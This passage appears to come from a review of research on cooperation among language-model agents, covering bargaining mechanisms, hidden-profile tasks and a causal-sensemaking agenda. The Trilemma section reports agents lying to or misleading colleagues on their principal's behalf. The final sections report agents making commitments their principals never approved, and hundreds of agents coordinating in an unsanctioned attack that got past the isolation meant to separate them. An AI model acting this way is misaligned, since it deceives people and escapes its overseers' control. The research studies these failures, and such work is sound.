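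| Mediation | Agents can let a third party act for them, depending on who else does so | 0.695 |
| Contracting | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.801 |

The researchers proved that each of these mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. The differences in results therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms. Tewolde suggests that a contract is easier to understand because it states the new incentives openly, while a reputation is a history that an agent has to interpret. The models did worse with the longer record than with the short one, which fits this explanation.

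A contract would also help with Zlotkin and Rosenschein's coin toss, where the losing robot would rather leave than spend 2 on the winner's goal. If both have agreed that a robot that leaves must pay the other 3, the loser does better by staying. Someone would still have to notice if it left and collect the payment.

CoopEval also simulated what happens if people copy the more successful models. Without a mechanism, the average score fell to 0.021, because the only model that sometimes cooperated disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the average rose above 0.99.

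Tewolde cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so another way of presenting reputations might do better. The games also specify every payoff, so the experiment tests whether agents keep to a beneficial plan, not whether they can find one when they disagree about the facts.

### Pooling what each agent knows

Psychologists study group knowledge with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone in the group knows point to a wrong answer. Each member also knows something the others don't, and only the combined facts reveal the right answer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of these studies in people, which found that groups spend much more time on the facts they all know than on those only one member knows. They also choose correctly less often than groups in which every member has all the facts.

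For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. The people can reach one town by a bridge, another by a tunnel, and a hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four agents know that a mudslide has blocked the trails, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the hill.

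The researchers tested 15 models, none newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Groups with the facts split among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, which was still 31 points below the model's accuracy with all the facts. Models that did well alone didn't reliably do well in groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between the two, at 75 points.

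People have the same difficulty, but to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after talking, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%.

More discussion didn't fix the problem. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Instructions to share all information raised its accuracy to 46.7%. Discussion helped larger groups less. It improved results by about 35 points for three agents and less than 1 point for seven, although the tasks also differed by group size.

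Li, Naito and Shirado changed the discussion in several ways on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

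Agents could nearly always work out the answer once they had the facts, so the main problem was sharing the facts. Weaker groups tended to agree on the first plausible option. Agents in better groups said when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

The structured protocol has two stages. In the first, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. In the second, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that they know different things. Simply asking some agents to disagree was less reliable. One dissenter in a group of four roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49.2%, but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

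The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. For most of them, GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 57 that the model could solve when given all the facts but almost never when given only some. The results therefore show how groups fail when common knowledge is misleading, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Revealing everything is also easy when each agent has only one private fact. Grosz and Kraus thought full disclosure impractical for real teams, and an agent may have thousands of documents, some confidential.

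### Goals and causal models at once

In the emergency task, the agents choose a destination but don't have to write down a causal model. In CausalSteward and the work on event reasoning, several agents build a causal graph together, but none of them gains from a particular answer.

None of these experiments has agents negotiate a goal and a causal model at the same time. The bargaining tests give each agent a fixed table of payoffs, so no fact about the world could change what a deal is worth. The hidden-profile tasks give everyone the same goal and leave only the facts to work out. A group could do well on both and still mistake Ada and Ben's dispute over causal models for a dispute over costs.

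Jain and Khurana (2026) think current training neglects this combination. In *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, they say that training models to match a label, satisfy an automatic checker or predict a simulated environment will "optimise for solitary performance", because these methods don't reward a model for tracking how a partner's understanding changes. Training on human approval can also make a model agree with a partner who is wrong.

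Their agenda concerns teams of people and AI. In their example, an assistant called Lev helps a physics teacher whose student draws correct diagrams but explains them wrongly. Lev suggests that the words, not the physics, may be confusing the student. The teacher tests this causal explanation with Lev and, because of it, changes her goal from re-teaching the diagrams to clarifying vocabulary.

Jain and Khurana sketch a training objective that covers both kinds of agreement:

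score = task reward − a × (gap between causal models) − b × (gap between goals)

The numbers a and b set how much each gap matters. Suppose the task reward is 10, a is 2, and Lev's model differs from the teacher's by 1 while their goals match. The score is 10 − 2 × 1 = 8. Lev could raise it to 10 by copying her model, even if she was wrong, as long as the mistake didn't reduce the task reward. Jain and Khurana don't want this, and say an assistant should challenge an expert when the evidence is against her. But they don't say how to measure agreement without simply rewarding it.

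For models written as graphs, the agenda suggests counting the links on which two graphs differ. This count could miss what matters for a decision. If Ada's and Ben's graphs differ only in the link from heating to mould, the count is 1, just as it would be if they differed only in a link irrelevant to their plans. The agenda also proposes training agents in worlds where each partner has a partial and biased view of the same process, but it reports no experiments.

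### When the real reason is confidential

An agent may know why its principal opposes a plan but be unable to reveal the reason. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) creates this situation in a simulated company, where four employees have their agents assign the week's work over a workplace chat. Alice and Carol are data scientists. One must work with Bob on the first task, and the other with Dan on the second. Their private messages show that both avoid Bob because he has harassed them, and neither wants this shared. Dan's agent keeps asking for the real reason anyone refuses a task.

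Alice's agent has four options. It can invent a reason, which is dishonest, or reveal the real one, which breaks a confidence. It can also refuse to explain, which blocks the decision unless Carol's agent gives in, or give in itself and take the task with Bob, which fails Alice.

The researchers ran seven open-weight models, whose reasoning they could read, ten times each. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice and Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected their colleagues by presenting a true but minor consideration as the real reason. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid assignment. The others usually failed because neither agent would concede.

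Many of the false or misleading reasons were about who was best suited to the task. Alice was poorly prepared for the task with Dan. Colleagues who heard that she was the best person for it would have thought they could settle the question by looking at her past work, but no evidence about her experience would have changed her agent's position.

Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had recognised in their reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those then reasoned their way to dismissing the objection. In a further test with five models, an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't reduce false claims. Instructions about confidentiality worked much better but had a drawback.

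| Confidentiality instruction | Agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Agents that didn't deceive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| Don't reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 21% |

The models differed widely. The researchers also tested two closed models, whose full reasoning they couldn't see. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misdirected in 11. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases, but when a colleague asked it for a meeting, it used the request as an excuse to avoid Bob in 8 of 10 runs.

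Sometimes an agent proposed a coin toss, which would have given Alice and Carol equal chances, but the others usually refused. Somebody tossed the coin in only two runs, and in one of them the loser kept claiming the task anyway. A contract is meant to prevent this kind of broken commitment, though a payment would do little to address Alice's reason for refusing.

Taraz and colleagues don't claim that these rates apply elsewhere. They built a single scenario in which no choice satisfies every demand, and some models suspected that they were in a test. The result still matters for any procedure that relies on agents giving reasons. An agent may misreport to protect its principal, even if nobody has told it to lie and it isn't mainly trying to improve its bargaining position.

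### Goals that no principal set

Levesque and colleagues define a joint persistent goal only by what the team members believe and want. Two agents could therefore be fully committed to a goal that neither of their principals chose, and their duty to report failure would be to each other, not to the principals.

Agents already make small commitments that go beyond what people wanted or approved. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but whose agent agreed to pay $900. In the Trilemma study, 31 of 180 agents offered a colleague's agent a favour (such as a review or help with a handover) that the employee who would have to provide it had never approved.

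Better tools for cooperation don't remove this risk. A contract that binds two agents to a plan for saving the crop would work just as well for fixing prices. Tewolde therefore wants tests of cooperation to measure who benefits and who is harmed.

In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of a much larger case, in which hundreds of agents coordinated in an unsanctioned attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluators had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

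One incident is enough to show that agents can coordinate on something their principals didn't ask for, and that isolation can fail. We don't know how often this happens, because nobody has counted the evaluations in which agents could have coordinated but didn't. The incident is also weak evidence about agents with ordinary jobs. Taraz and colleagues point out that the agents in the largest incidents of 2026 already had an adversarial task, such as a cybersecurity test, so they didn't have to think of attacking something on their own.

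It is also hard to tell from the outcome whether the agents had a group goal. Hundreds of agents with similar models and instructions may do the same thing for the same reason, like drivers who all turn off a blocked road. Messages between them are better evidence, but agents can exchange useful information while each pursues its own aim. It would be stronger evidence if agents kept working for the others after finishing their own part, or told the rest when they found that the plan had failed.
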